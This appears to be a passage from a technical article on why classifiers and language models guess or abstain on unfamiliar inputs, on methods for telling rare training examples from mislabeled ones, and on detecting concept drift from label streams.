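The sum runs over the unfamiliar training examples, sᵢ is the answer or reward for example i in the training data, and L is the loss. When L is cross-entropy, the best blind guess matches the answer frequencies among the unfamiliar examples. The optimal constant solution in image classifiers instead uses the frequencies in the whole training set.

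Kang and colleagues trained one model on MMLU with answers spread evenly over A, B, C and D for familiar questions, but split evenly between B and C for unfamiliar ones. If half of the questions were unfamiliar, B and C would each make up 37.5% of all training answers, and A and D 12.5% each. As test questions became less familiar, the model's output approached 50% B and 50% C. A second model, trained with answers spread evenly for all questions, approached an even spread over the four options. If the correct answer were D, a 50–50 split between B and C would give the true class a probability near zero, although the model's confidence would be only 0.5.

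For TriviaQA, the researchers compared three sets of training answers:

| Training answers | Behavior as test questions become less familiar |
|---|---|
| Correct answers throughout | More wrong answers |
| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions, correct answers for the rest | More "I don't know" |
| The same number of "I don't know" answers, unrelated to familiarity | No change in how often the model answers "I don't know" |

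The last row shows that the model had to learn the phrase together with unfamiliar questions, and did not simply learn to use the phrase more often.

Rewards had a similar effect. In a version trained by reinforcement learning, the model gained 2 points for a correct answer and lost 3 for a wrong one, so guessing among four options scored 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 on average. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when it also lost 3 points for abstaining, but increasingly abstained when there was no penalty for doing so. Without that penalty, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above 60%.

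Training on little-known facts can also make a model fail to use facts it has stored. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* reports that fine-tuning Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on little-known facts, all of them true, lowered factual accuracy by 5–10% compared with fine-tuning on well-known facts. In the paper's theory, such training can lead a model to ignore the name in a question and give a generic, plausible answer, even when it has stored the right one.

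Kang and colleagues fine-tuned each model for a single task, and they say their account applies better to entirely unfamiliar questions than to partly familiar ones. General assistants go through several kinds of training on mixed data, so the experiments don't establish what the assistants' default answers are.

### How often current models abstain

In tests, newer models differ widely in how often they decline to answer. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 194 multiple-choice questions based on Arctic research, with "I abstain from answering" as one option. When the correct answer was among the options, ChatGPT Astra abstained 63.0% of the time, three Claude models between 36.1% and 48.5%, two Gemini models between 6.0% and 6.4%, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol 0.2% and ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never.

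The researchers then replaced the correct answer with another wrong one. On average, the models abstained only 5 percentage points more often, and the largest increases were 11.1 points for ChatGPT Astra and 10.8 for Claude Fable 5.1. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol still chose a wrong option in roughly 90% of cases or more. Abstention rates therefore depended much more on the model than on whether a correct option was available.

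The abstentions aren't necessarily all mistakes. The questions concern specialised findings, and a model that doesn't know the answer has the same reason to abstain whether or not the correct option is listed. ChatGPT Astra, which abstained most, was also the most accurate when it answered. But ignorance can't easily explain why Sol and Terra almost always answered, even when every option was wrong.

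*KGHaluBench* (2026) separates knowledge from the tendency to abstain more clearly, although with older models. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each gave acceptable descriptions for 38.8% of the people and things in the benchmark's questions. Llama abstained on 31% of all questions and invented something on 30%, while Gemma abstained on under 3% and invented something on 59%. Among newer models, GPT-5-Mini abstained on 50% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 4 on 49%.

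A model may answer even when its internal scores partly distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They took the highest logit of any word that could begin an answer and subtracted the highest logit of any word that could begin an abstention. When the difference was positive, the model almost always answered. On average, the difference was higher for a random answerable question than for a random unanswerable one 81% of the time. But it was positive for 27% of unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B. A small classifier trained on the activity of selected parts of each model decided correctly 12 percentage points more often, so the models contained evidence that their outputs did not fully reflect.

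### Where the comparison with image classifiers holds

The closest parallel with the image classifiers is an output that depends little on the input. In both the collapsed models and the tumor classifier, a fixed boundary or offset can hide differences that remain in the scores. The blind guess corresponds to the image classifiers' fallback to the label frequencies.

An image classifier's default comes from its training and stays the same until someone changes the network, but a language model's default can also come from the prompt. When Guo and Yuan used "ancient" and "modern" as labels, Llama-3 answered "ancient" 98% of the time with alternating examples, but mostly "modern" when they grouped the same examples in pairs. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 4,442 opinion prompts. When a model kept giving one answer, that preference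 persisted in a different scenario only about a quarter of the time.

Open-ended answers differ further because they have no fixed set of classes. Kang and colleagues asked a fine-tuned model for the premise of "Sam and Friends", an obscure puppet show, and it described a small yellow dog named Sam who lives with a boy. The description is wrong but takes its main character from the title, somewhat like a look-alike error. The model would invent something different for another obscure show, so no exact answer would dominate across questions. Grouping answers by type might show that the model almost always invents a plot. The true-class probability has no simple counterpart, because the model divides its probability among the many possible wordings of a correct answer.

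## Training experiments that separate rare examples from wrong labels

A low probability for the recorded label doesn't show whether a training image is rare, like the front-facing car, or mislabeled, like the side view labeled "cat". *An Adaptive Data cleaning Framework for Noisy Label Detection* (2026) notes that EL2N, a common difficulty score based on the distance between the network's output and the recorded label, can also be high in both cases.

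Rare and mislabeled images can become harder to tell apart as training goes on. In *A Tale Of Two Long Tails*, D'souza, Nussbaum and colleagues (2021) trained networks without augmentation (random changes to the training images). The networks gave rare and mislabeled images similarly low probabilities, and by the end of training, ranking images by probability couldn't separate the two groups. The researchers then tested whether extra variants of difficult images would help the network learn the rare ones but not the mislabeled ones.

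### Extra augmentation for the hardest fifth

They built training sets from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with 20% mislabeled, 20% atypical and 60% typical images. The mislabeled images had randomly shuffled labels, so about a tenth of those in CIFAR-10 would have kept the right label by chance. There were two versions of "atypical":

- In the frequency version, each atypical image appears once and each typical image twice. To keep the size of the training set the same, the researchers left out 30% of the original images.
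- In the consistency version, the atypical images are the fifth with the lowest C-scores, a published estimate of how well an image agrees with the rest of the data. This version keeps every original image.

A WideResNet then trained for 60 epochs with no augmentation, standard augmentation (random flips and crops of every image), or targeted augmentation. The targeted method altered all images for the first three epochs. After that, it re-ranked the images every epoch and altered only the 20% with the lowest probability for their recorded label.

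With standard augmentation, the atypical images rose in the ranking while the mislabeled ones stayed near the bottom. Late in training the mislabeled images began to rise as well, which D'souza and colleagues attribute to memorisation. Targeted augmentation kept the two groups apart until the end. Test accuracy was less consistent:

| Training set | No augmentation | Standard | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
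| CIFAR-10, frequency | 60.7% | 67.7% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-10, consistency | 72.1% | 77.0% | 85.4% |
| CIFAR-100, frequency | 36.7% | 54.3% | 48.8% |
| CIFAR-100, consistency | 42.7% | 60.4% | 56.4% |

For comparison, the same network reached 93.1% and 77.5% on the original data sets. Targeted augmentation beat standard augmentation by up to 15 points on CIFAR-10 but did worse on CIFAR-100, so separating the two groups better doesn't guarantee a better classifier. CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many images per class, so its typical images may need augmentation too.

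The frequency version is a mild test of rarity, because its "rare" images are ordinary photographs that appear once instead of twice. The consistency version is closer to the case of the front-facing car. Flips and crops only move the same car slightly and don't add a new one. The fifth of the data that receives augmentation also matches the share of labels that were deliberately made wrong. A developer with real data wouldn't know that share.

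### Scores from a single training run

Other methods leave training unchanged and record how the output on each image develops. Consider a bird labeled "dog". Each update on that image raises its score for dog, while updates on correctly labeled birds raise its score for bird. Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, measure this conflict with the margin, the logit of the recorded label y minus the highest other logit, averaged over T epochs:

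AUM = (1/T) Σₜ [z_y(t) − max_{i≠y} z_i(t)]

They stop before the first drop in the learning rate, when the network has memorised few of the wrong labels.

No fixed cutoff for the average margin works for every data set. When 40% of the labels were wrong, most CIFAR-10 images with negative average margins were mislabeled, but on CIFAR-100 up to 40% of the correctly labeled images also had negative averages. Pleiss and colleagues therefore move a small random share of the images into an extra class. Those labels are certainly wrong, so these images show what margins to expect from mislabeled data. The method flags any remaining image whose average margin is below the 99th percentile of the moved images' averages. A second run checks the images that the first run moved.

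On CIFAR-10 with 40% random wrong labels, removing the flagged images lowered the test error from 43.3% to 12.5%, compared with 9.7% for a network trained only on the correctly labeled images. On the original CIFAR-100, the method removed 13% of the images and the error fell from 33.0% to 31.8%. Northcutt and colleagues found label errors in about 6% of the CIFAR-100 test set. If the training set has a similar error rate, more than half of the removed images had acceptable labels. The overall error still fell without them, but the error on rare kinds of image could have risen.

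The margin method fails when the wrong labels follow a pattern. Suppose annotators label 40% of birds "dog" and label the rest correctly. The network learns to give birds a probability of about 0.6 for "bird" and 0.4 for "dog", so a mislabeled bird has a margin of ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.4. A bird assigned to the invented class, which gets a probability of about 1/11, has a margin of about −1.8. The mislabeled bird is above the cutoff, so the method doesn't remove it. With 40% noise of this kind on CIFAR-10, the test error was 41.3% after cleaning, hardly better than the 43.7% without cleaning, while the best competing method reached 16.0%.

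Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, use probabilities instead of logits. They place each example on a map according to the mean and standard deviation of the probability of its recorded label:

μ = (1/E) Σₑ pₑ(y | x)

σ = √[(1/E) Σₑ (pₑ(y | x) − μ)²]

Here pₑ is the network's probability after epoch e, and E is the number of epochs. The paper calls μ "confidence", although it isn't the largest probability in the output. Examples with a high μ and low σ are easy to learn, those with a high σ are ambiguous, and those with a low μ and low σ are hard to learn.

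To find out whether the hard region contains wrong labels, the researchers flipped 1% of the labels in WinoGrande, a set of commonsense questions. A simple classifier that used only μ separated flipped from unflipped examples perfectly in a balanced test. They then applied it to the original data and relabeled a sample by hand. Of the flagged examples, 67% in WinoGrande and 76% in SNLI, a set of sentence pairs, were mislabeled or ambiguous. The remaining 33% and 24% were neither, so hard and wrong examples share a region of the map.

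Many hard examples are also useful, so deleting all of them would remove much of the data that helps a model learn. A model trained on the hardest third of WinoGrande scored 77.9% on the validation set, while one trained on a random third scored 73.3%.

The standard deviation is a less reliable guide than the mean. In *Dataset Cartography*, mislabeled examples mostly have a low σ, but *Learning from Training Dynamics* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2022) found that the probability varied more for mislabeled images than for correctly labeled ones. The length of training could explain the difference. A wrong label's probability stays low throughout if the network never learns it, but rises from near 0 to near 1 if the network trains long enough to memorise it.

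Jia and colleagues train a second network on the whole sequence of probabilities, so they don't have to choose a summary. They use a data set with deliberately wrong labels. In *Learning Discriminative Dynamics with Label Corruption for Noisy Label Detection*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) add copies of images, give the copies random wrong labels, and group the sequences into two clusters. They assume that random errors are easier to spot than other kinds. Both methods learn from artificial errors, so they still depend on real errors behaving similarly. Detection also depends heavily on how well the underlying classifier performs and how its developers tune it, according to *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025).

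### Entropy with a sign

Entropy usually falls during training on correctly labeled images and stays high on mislabeled ones, but it doesn't always distinguish hard examples from wrong labels. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows nearly identical entropy curves for a mole whose correct label was hard to learn and another mole mislabeled as melanoma. Entropy depends only on how the probability is spread across classes, not on whether the predicted class matches the label.

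Their remedy, the signed entropy integral, adds up the entropy over all epochs but counts it as negative whenever the predicted class differs from the recorded label:

SEI = Σₜ sₜ H(pₜ), where sₜ is +1 if prediction and label agree and −1 if they don't

A hard image with a correct label starts with negative terms and later gains positive ones, while a mislabeled image's terms tend to stay negative. The cutoff again comes from images in an invented class.

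The researchers planted wrong labels in three medical image collections and measured detection with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged images that are mislabeled with the share of mislabeled images that the method flags. On prostate tissue with 30% wrong labels, signed entropy scored 82% and plain entropy 64%. On skin lesions with 10% wrong labels, they scored 48% and 35%. A score of 48% means that false alarms and missed errors together outnumbered correct detections by more than two to one. On CIFAR-100N, where human annotators made the mistakes, signed entropy scored 81% and the margin method 75%.

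Oddly, when a network gives another class a probability of 0.99, the entropy is close to 0, so this strong disagreement with the label adds almost nothing to the formula's score. *LiNC* (2026) instead compares the loss on a label with the entropy of the output, and treats the label as less reliable when the loss is higher. With two classes and a probability of 0.01 for the recorded one, the loss is 4.6 and the entropy 0.06, which counts strongly against the label. A correctly labeled rare image would also fail this test if the network confidently misclassified it early in training.

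### Forgetting after training on other images

Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, instead measure how long a network retains a learned label. They randomly split the training set into halves A and B, train a network on A until it fits every label, and then continue training on B alone. The forgetting time of an image in A is the first epoch of the second stage after which the network never again predicts the image's recorded label.

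If A contains a side view of a car labeled "cat", training on B soon overturns the wrong label because B contains many side views labeled "car". If A contains a kind of car that B lacks, no example in B contradicts its label. Maini and colleagues proved this for a linear model in which different kinds of image have features at right angles. At an intermediate stage, the model has forgotten the mislabeled examples but still classifies the rare ones correctly. If training continues without limit, it forgets the rare ones too, because updates on other images add random changes that slowly erase what it learned about them.

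On real images with 10% wrong labels, the researchers computed the chance that each score ranks a random mislabeled image as more suspicious than a random correctly labeled one:

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch at which the network learns the label | 0.740 | 0.700 |
| Share of epochs with the label predicted, first stage | 0.900 | 0.899 |
| Total probability of the label, first stage | 0.947 | 0.860 |
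| Forgetting time | 0.938 | 0.865 |
| Learning and forgetting combined | 0.958 | 0.926 |

Forgetting time wasn't the best individual score on either data set, but the combination beat every individual score. The total probability in the third row gives the same ranking as the mean in *Dataset Cartography*. Most correctly labeled images are ordinary, so these figures give little information about rare ones.

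A separate experiment tested rarity using 20 broad CIFAR-100 classes, each made up of five kinds of object with 32 to 500 images each. The network learned the smaller groups later, but forgetting time was only weakly related to group size. However, even the smallest groups had about 16 images in each half, so B still contained similar examples. In CIFAR-10, even without planted label errors, removing late-learned images did more harm than removing random ones, while removing quickly forgotten images did less. This is good evidence that late-learned images are valuable and that quickly forgotten ones mostly aren't.

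The method also needs a suitable learning rate. If the rate is very small, the network learns B without forgetting A, and if it is very large, the network may forget everything.

A network can also quickly forget a correctly labeled image that shares features with another class. When Maini and colleagues trained a network to tell horses from airplanes, horses against blue backgrounds and airplanes against green ones were among the first images it forgot. The network associated blue with airplanes and green with horses, so training on B pushed its predictions for these images toward the wrong class. A front-facing car whose headlights resemble a cat's eyes could be forgotten quickly for the same reason. The proof excludes this case by assuming that a rare image shares no features with other kinds of images.

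### Loss that other data could reduce

Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, ask how much training on an example would improve predictions on separate data. Answering this directly would require training on every candidate. By Bayes' rule, though, the amount by which an example would help to predict the labels of a separate "holdout" set equals the amount by which the holdout set helps to predict the example's label. The researchers approximate this with

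reducible loss = L(y | x; D) − L(y | x; H)

The first term is the current network's loss on the example after training on data D. The second is the loss of another, often much smaller, network trained only on the holdout set H. If neither network can predict the label, both terms are large and their difference is small. At each step, the method draws a large batch, usually of 320 examples, and trains on the 10% with the largest differences.

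On CIFAR-10 with 10% random wrong labels, this network reached 91% accuracy, compared with 85% for training in random order. Choosing the examples with the highest loss, without subtracting anything, gave 28%, because so many of them were mislabeled. On Clothing-1M, a million clothing photographs with labels taken from the web, the method reached 69% accuracy in 2 epochs instead of 30.

But rare examples also have a high holdout loss, so the method gives some of them low priority, much as it does wrong labels. This is deliberate, since rare examples are less relevant to most future inputs. One test kept all the images in 20 CIFAR-100 classes but only 6% of those in the other 80. The method chose somewhat fewer images from the reduced classes than random selection did. Mindermann and colleagues warn that this could affect minority groups, and suggest a holdout set in which every group is well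 represented.

### Two images under every method

This example applies all these signals to the front view correctly labeled "car" and the side view wrongly labeled "cat". Suppose car and cat are the only classes. At five points in training, the network gives the front view's label probabilities of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, and the side view's label probabilities of 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.3. Suppose also that the holdout set has few front views, so the holdout network gives the front view's label a probability of only 0.1, and the side view's label 0.01.

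| Signal | Front view labeled "car" | Side view labeled "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| Rank under targeted augmentation | Rises | Stays low |
| Average margin | −0.7 | −2.7 |
| Mean and standard deviation of the label's probability | 0.39 and 0.32 | 0.10 and 0.10 |
| Total entropy | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Total signed entropy | −0.1 | −1.4 |
| Forgetting on the second half | Late, or early if the headlights look like a cat's eyes | Early |
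| Reducible loss at the third point | −1.1 | −1.6 |

Plain entropy wrongly marks the front view as suspicious, rather than the mislabeled side view. The margin, the mean probability and signed entropy are all higher for the front view, largely because the network has learned it by the fourth point. After only two points, signed entropy would be −0.5 for the front view and −0.2 for the side view, which reverses the order. Reducible loss would select neither image. If the holdout set had enough front views for its network to give "car" a probability of 0.9, the front view's reducible loss would be +1.1, and the method would probably train on it.

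### Where the network stores them

If networks stored memorised errors in one place, developers could look for them there. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (Maini, Mozer and colleagues, 2023) tested earlier work that placed memorisation in the last few layers. The researchers trained networks on CIFAR-10 with 10% random wrong labels, then reset one layer at a time and retrained it only on the correctly labelled images. For most layers, including the last ones, the network again predicted nearly all the wrong labels, even though the retrained layer had not been trained on them since the reset, so the other layers already held the necessary information.

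The difference was clearer for individual channels. The researchers switched off the most important channels for an image, one at a time, until the prediction changed. This took an average of 5.1 channels for mislabeled images and 15.7 for correctly labeled ones, and in both cases the channels were spread over many layers. When used to detect wrong labels, this count ranked a mislabeled image as more suspect than a correctly labeled one 89% of the time.

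They also found a way to choose where memorisation happens. In "example-tied dropout", some units are always active, and each training image has a few others that are active only when the network trains on that image. Switching off the image-specific units afterwards had these effects on CIFAR-10:

| Images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Training images with wrong labels | 99.3% | 3.1% |
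| Other training images | 99.9% | 90.8% |
| Test images | 79.3% | 82.7% |

The network stopped predicting the wrong labels, but it also stopped predicting about 9% of the others. Most of these belonged to examples that were unusual, ambiguous or mislabeled in the original data. The units that stored planted errors therefore also stored real exceptions. Test accuracy rose, so removing both helped on balance, but the exceptions may still have been useful.

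Maini and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the layer tests on atypical images without planted errors. Memorisation was spread over many layers, and the atypical images had as much total influence on the weights as the far more numerous typical ones. Maini and colleagues didn't report the channel count for atypical images, so that measure may distinguish mislabelled images from typical ones but not from atypical ones.

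### When more similar data can't settle it

These methods assume that similar data will support a correct label and conflict with a wrong one, so they only work when similar data exists. Suppose a training set contains a single photograph of a car half buried in snow. Augmentation produces only crops of that photograph, and neither a second half nor a holdout set contains another one. Because forgetting time measures conflict with other data rather than correctness, the network might forget a wrong label for this photograph as slowly as a correct one.

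A kind of image that appears several times in a collection may still be missing from the holdout set. If the holdout set is a random tenth of the collection, the probability that it contains none of the m images of that kind is 0.9ᵐ, which is 35% for ten images and 0.5% for fifty.

Mistakenly deleting a correctly labeled image also does the most harm when the image is rare. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026) argues that missing a wrong label often does more harm than removing a correct one, especially in large data sets with many redundant images. That is reasonable for ordinary side views of cars, but if only one image shows a snow-covered car, no other image can replace it.

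Removing examples that an audit flags as mislabeled could lower accuracy even if the audit rarely flags correct labels. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) looks for wrong labels using only a trained network and its labeled training set. About 93% of the examples it counts have wrong labels, and it flags at most 1.0% of a clean training set. Retraining without the flagged examples raised test accuracy in all 22 noisy settings, by 11.5 points on average. But 1% of a clean CIFAR-100 training set would be 500 images, and Feldman and Zhang lost 2.6 points of accuracy by removing at most 1,000 influential images. Whether an audit does similar damage depends on which images it flags, and the overall rate doesn't show that.

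The opposite problem is a wrong label that is easy to learn because annotators made the same mistake on similar examples. If they labeled every front view "cat", the network would easily learn that rule. The labels would have large margins and high probabilities, training on the second half would reinforce them, and a model trained on a holdout set with the same mistakes would predict them. Extra augmentation would help the network learn them even better. The margin method failed even when only 40% of one class had the same wrong label, and corruption that pushed many images toward one label had a similar effect on Co-Teaching.

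Li and colleagues tested signed entropy on label errors that favor easily confused classes, and it still did well. But their formula weights each wrong class by e raised to its entry in a confusion matrix. If those entries are rates between 0 and 1, the most confused class can be at most about 2.7 times as likely as one that is never confused, a much weaker pattern than labeling every bird as a dog.

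Wrong labels may also fall mainly on hard inputs, where annotators are unsure. *Dissecting Sample Hardness* (2024) separates errors that depend on the input from random errors and from errors that depend only on the class. Most of the cleanest experiments exclude input-dependent errors. D'souza and colleagues shuffled labels only among the images they hadn't chosen as atypical, and Swayamdipta and colleagues flipped the labels of only easy examples. In these tests the network usually has strong evidence for the right answer, so a wrong label stands out.

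If a front view of a car were mislabeled "boat", the network might predict "cat", which disagrees with the recorded label but is also wrong. The methods could correctly flag the image, but replacing its label with the prediction would leave it mislabeled. If the label were "car", the same prediction would make a correct label look suspicious. The CIFAR-100N result suggests that signed entropy handles many real human errors, but it doesn't show how well the method handles the atypical ones.

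New data can help in all three situations if someone checks the labels independently. Fifty more labels from the annotators who call every front view a cat would only strengthen the mistake.

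## Evidence from data that change over time

The date of a label can help distinguish causes that look the same in a fixed training set. Suppose a classifier trained on last year's labels sorts photographs of cars into "recent model" and "older model". This year an annotator labels a photograph "older", but last year's annotators called that type of car recent. The annotator may have made a mistake, or the type may no longer count as recent, which would be a concept shift.

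### From one contrary label to ten

Suppose annotators get 10% of labels wrong, and the prior chance that the rule for this type of car has changed is 1 in 1,000. A label that contradicts the old rule has a probability of 0.1 if the rule is the same and 0.9 if it has changed. Bayes' rule then gives

P(change | one contrary label) = (0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.1) ≈ 0.009

A single contrary label therefore raises the probability that the rule has changed to only about 0.9%. In 100,000 cases like this, about 90 contrary labels would come from a new rule and 9,990 from mistakes.

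If annotators make their mistakes independently, each further contrary label multiplies the odds of a change by 9, and each label that follows the old rule divides them by 9:

| Contrary labels in a row | Probability that the rule has changed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% |
| 2 | 7.5% |
| 3 | 42% |
| 4 | 87% |
| 5 | 98% |

Ten labels can be enough to show that the rule has changed, even if one of them follows the old rule. The probability that at least nine of ten similar cars have contrary labels is about 0.000000009 under noise alone and about 0.74 under a change. After such a result, the odds favor a change by about 80,000 to 1. A lower threshold gives an earlier warning but more false alarms. For example, if a monitor checks 1,000 types of car and raises an alarm after three contrary labels in a row, noise alone will cause about one false alarm per round.

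An overconfident network can make an ordinary labeling mistake look like strong evidence of a new rule, so its output is a poor substitute for the 10% noise rate. Suppose the network gives the new label a probability of 0.001, and a developer takes this as the chance of seeing that label under the old rule. A single contrary label would then raise the probability of a change to 47%.

The ten cars must be similar because a new rule may affect only some cars. If the rule has changed for 5% of all cars, a randomly chosen car will get a contrary label 14% of the time instead of 10%, and ten labels are too few to detect such a small difference. The labels must also be recent. If five of the ten date from before the change, the chance of seeing nine or more contrary labels falls from 0.74 to about 0.0003. Meeting both requirements can be hard, because a short period may not contain ten similar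 cars.

The calculation also fails if the mistakes have a common cause. Suppose one annotator labels all ten cars, and there is a 1 in 100 chance that they misunderstood the instructions for this type. After ten contrary labels, a misunderstanding would be about ten times as probable as a new rule.

### Rare inputs, noise and concept shift

"Contrary" here means contrary to earlier labels on similar inputs, and not to the network's prediction. Ten front views labeled "car" may all contradict a network that predicts "cat". But if the few front views in the training data also had the label "car", the rule hasn't changed. The three causes differ as follows:

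| | Rare type of input | Label noise | Concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar inputs in the training data | Few | Few or many | Often many |
| New labels on similar inputs | Agree with one another | Contrary labels don't repeat consistently | Agree with one another |
| Earlier labels on similar inputs | The same as the new ones, if any exist | Mostly the usual label | A different label |
| Useful response | Collect more examples of the type | Check or relabel | Replace outdated labels and retrain |

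If the training data contain no similar inputs, new labels aren't enough to tell a rare type from a concept shift, because there is no earlier rule to compare them with. Dates also matter when cleaning training data, because the signals for mislabeled images don't use them. In a set with 900 labels from before a change and 100 from after it, those signals would tend to flag the 100 that are now correct.

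### How fast to learn from a surprise

People and animals face the same ambiguity when they learn from rewards. Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity*, and volatility, describe a learner that estimates an average reward from noisy outcomes while the true average drifts. They call the variance of the drift volatility (v) and the variance of the noise stochasticity (s). After each outcome, the learner updates its estimate:

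new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

α = (w + v) / (w + v + s)

Here w is the learner's current uncertainty about the average, also expressed as a variance, and α is the learning rate. If w and v are 1 and s is 2, α is 0.5. Raising v to 4 increases α to 0.71, because old outcomes are a worse guide to the present. Raising s to 8 while keeping v at 1 lowers α to 0.2, because each new outcome carries less information.

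Volatility and stochasticity both make outcomes more surprising, so a learner has to use the order of the outcomes, not just the size of a surprise, to tell which one has increased. Suppose the learner expects a reward of 10 and gets 14. If the next few rewards are also near 14, the average has probably changed, but if they return to about 10, the 14 was probably noise. Volatility increases the correlation between successive outcomes, while stochasticity reduces it.

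Piray and Daw's model estimates volatility (v) and stochasticity (s) together. In simulations with high and low values of each, it recovered the differences in both and adjusted the learning rate in the right direction. Piray and Daw then disabled one estimate at a time. Without an estimate of stochasticity, the model treated noise as volatility and learned faster as the noise increased, when it should have learned more slowly. Without an estimate of volatility, it learned more slowly as the true average became less stable, when it should have learned faster.

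A well-known result from animal experiments supports estimating both volatility and noise. Animals that were rewarded on only some trials take longer to stop responding when rewards end than animals that were rewarded every time. The model that estimates both quantities reproduces this result because it treats the irregular rewards as noise. Models that estimate only volatility predict the opposite.

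The formula assumes bell-shaped noise and gradual drift, so it doesn't apply directly to class labels. But a developer can still err by retraining heavily on every contrary label, which lets noise into the classifier, or by dismissing contrary labels as noise, which keeps an outdated rule in use.

### Detectors that track errors

Most concept-drift detectors look for a lasting change in a stream of data. The survey *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) describes methods built on a learner as the most widely studied and applied. It distinguishes real drift, which changes the relationship between inputs and labels, from virtual drift, which changes only the distribution of inputs. Either can be abrupt, gradual, incremental or recurring.

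One way to detect a lasting change is to add up small deviations. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, use this statistic:

S₀ = 0, Sₕ = max(0, Sₕ₋₁ + |Aₕ − A₀| − ε)

A₀ is the model's accuracy in the period it trained on, Aₕ is its accuracy h periods later, and ε is a tolerance for random variation. The method reports drift when Sₕ exceeds a threshold λ. For example, if A₀ is 0.90, ε is 0.02 and λ is 0.15, and accuracy falls to 0.84 and stays there, Sₕ grows by 0.04 per period and exceeds λ in the fourth. If accuracy recovers after one bad period, Sₕ returns to 0. Because the formula uses the absolute difference, an improvement in accuracy also counts as drift.

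Iovine and colleagues applied the statistic to satellite images, with λ at 0.15 and up to six later years for each model. For a network that they kept fine-tuning on new data, they started the count from ten different years. The statistic crossed the threshold in two of the ten cases, after two and six years. They recorded the other eight as 7, which gives an average of 6.4 years. Other methods averaged between 6.0 and 6.7 years. The researchers interpret this as a common limit on how long models stay useful, but the cap of 7 could produce much of the agreement.

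An error count also doesn't show why performance changed. Suppose a classifier's error rate rises from 10% to 18%. The labeling rule may have reversed for a tenth of the inputs, so that the classifier now gets 90% of them wrong. Alternatively, a tenth of the inputs may belong to a rare type that it gets wrong just as often. Or the classifier may be as good as before, and the additional disagreements may come from careless annotators. To tell these cases apart, a developer needs to group the errors by type of input and compare their labels with older ones.

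### When the inputs stay the same

Without new labels, a monitor can't detect a change in the rule relating inputs to labels if the distribution of inputs stays the same. A fixed network's output depends only on its input, so the distributions of its representations, confidence and predicted classes also stay the same.

For example, suppose a two-class network is 95% accurate and its mean confidence is also 0.95. The correct labels then swap for a tenth of the inputs, on which the network had also been 95% accurate. Accuracy falls to 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 5% = 86%, but mean confidence stays at 0.95 because the inputs themselves have not changed. CALD, the monitor for tabular data, has the same limit.

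Labels can also arrive too late to be useful. If a lender learns only after a year whether a borrower has repaid, the first labels that contradict the old rule arrive a year after it changes. Until then, the lender has to rely on indirect signs. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) warns that a monitoring system with a single detection method will have unknown blind spots.

Many real changes alter the inputs. *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records* describes a neural network trained on patient records up to the end of 2013 to predict heart failure and stroke. Its performance declined gradually, then fell rapidly between October and December 2015, around the time the records switched to a new system of diagnosis codes. A monitor could have detected the new codes without data on which patients later fell ill, but detecting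 them wouldn't have shown how much worse the predictions had become.

Epic, a medical software company, makes a widely used model that predicts sepsis. According to *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift*, its developers built it with data from 2013 to 2015. On data from 2018 and 2019 at Michigan Medicine, the model performed below expectation and produced many spurious alerts. Both the period and the hospital had changed, so we can't tell from this result how much of the problem was due to time.

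### Splitting a drop in accuracy

With labels from both the old data and the new, researchers can estimate how much of a drop comes from changed inputs and how much from changed labeling. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, compare labels only on inputs that are reasonably common in both data sets. If p(x) and q(x) are the frequencies of input x in the old and new data, they define a shared mix of inputs in which x has a weight proportional to

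p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

Suppose the old data contain 90% side views of cars and 10% front views, and the new data contain the reverse. The shared mix then has equal numbers of each. Suppose also that the classifier's error rate on side views stays at 2%, while new labels raise its error rate on front views from 30% to 50%. The method moves from the old data to the new in three steps:

| Mix of inputs | Labels | Average error | Increase |
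|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 4.8% | |
| Shared | Old | 16.0% | 11.2 points |
| Shared | New | 26.0% | 10.0 points |
| New | New | 45.2% | 19.2 points |

The 10-point step measures the effect of the changed labeling, and the other two steps measure the effect of the changed inputs. The size of the labeling step depends on the mix of photographs, since the same new labels would add 2 points on the old mix and 18 on the new one. The researchers report that other reasonable definitions of the shared mix led to similar qualitative conclusions in their tests.

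Nobody knows p(x) and q(x) for whole photographs or census records, so the researchers train a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, as Kang and colleagues did to measure the size of a shift. They give the most weight to inputs that this classifier can't confidently assign to either set.

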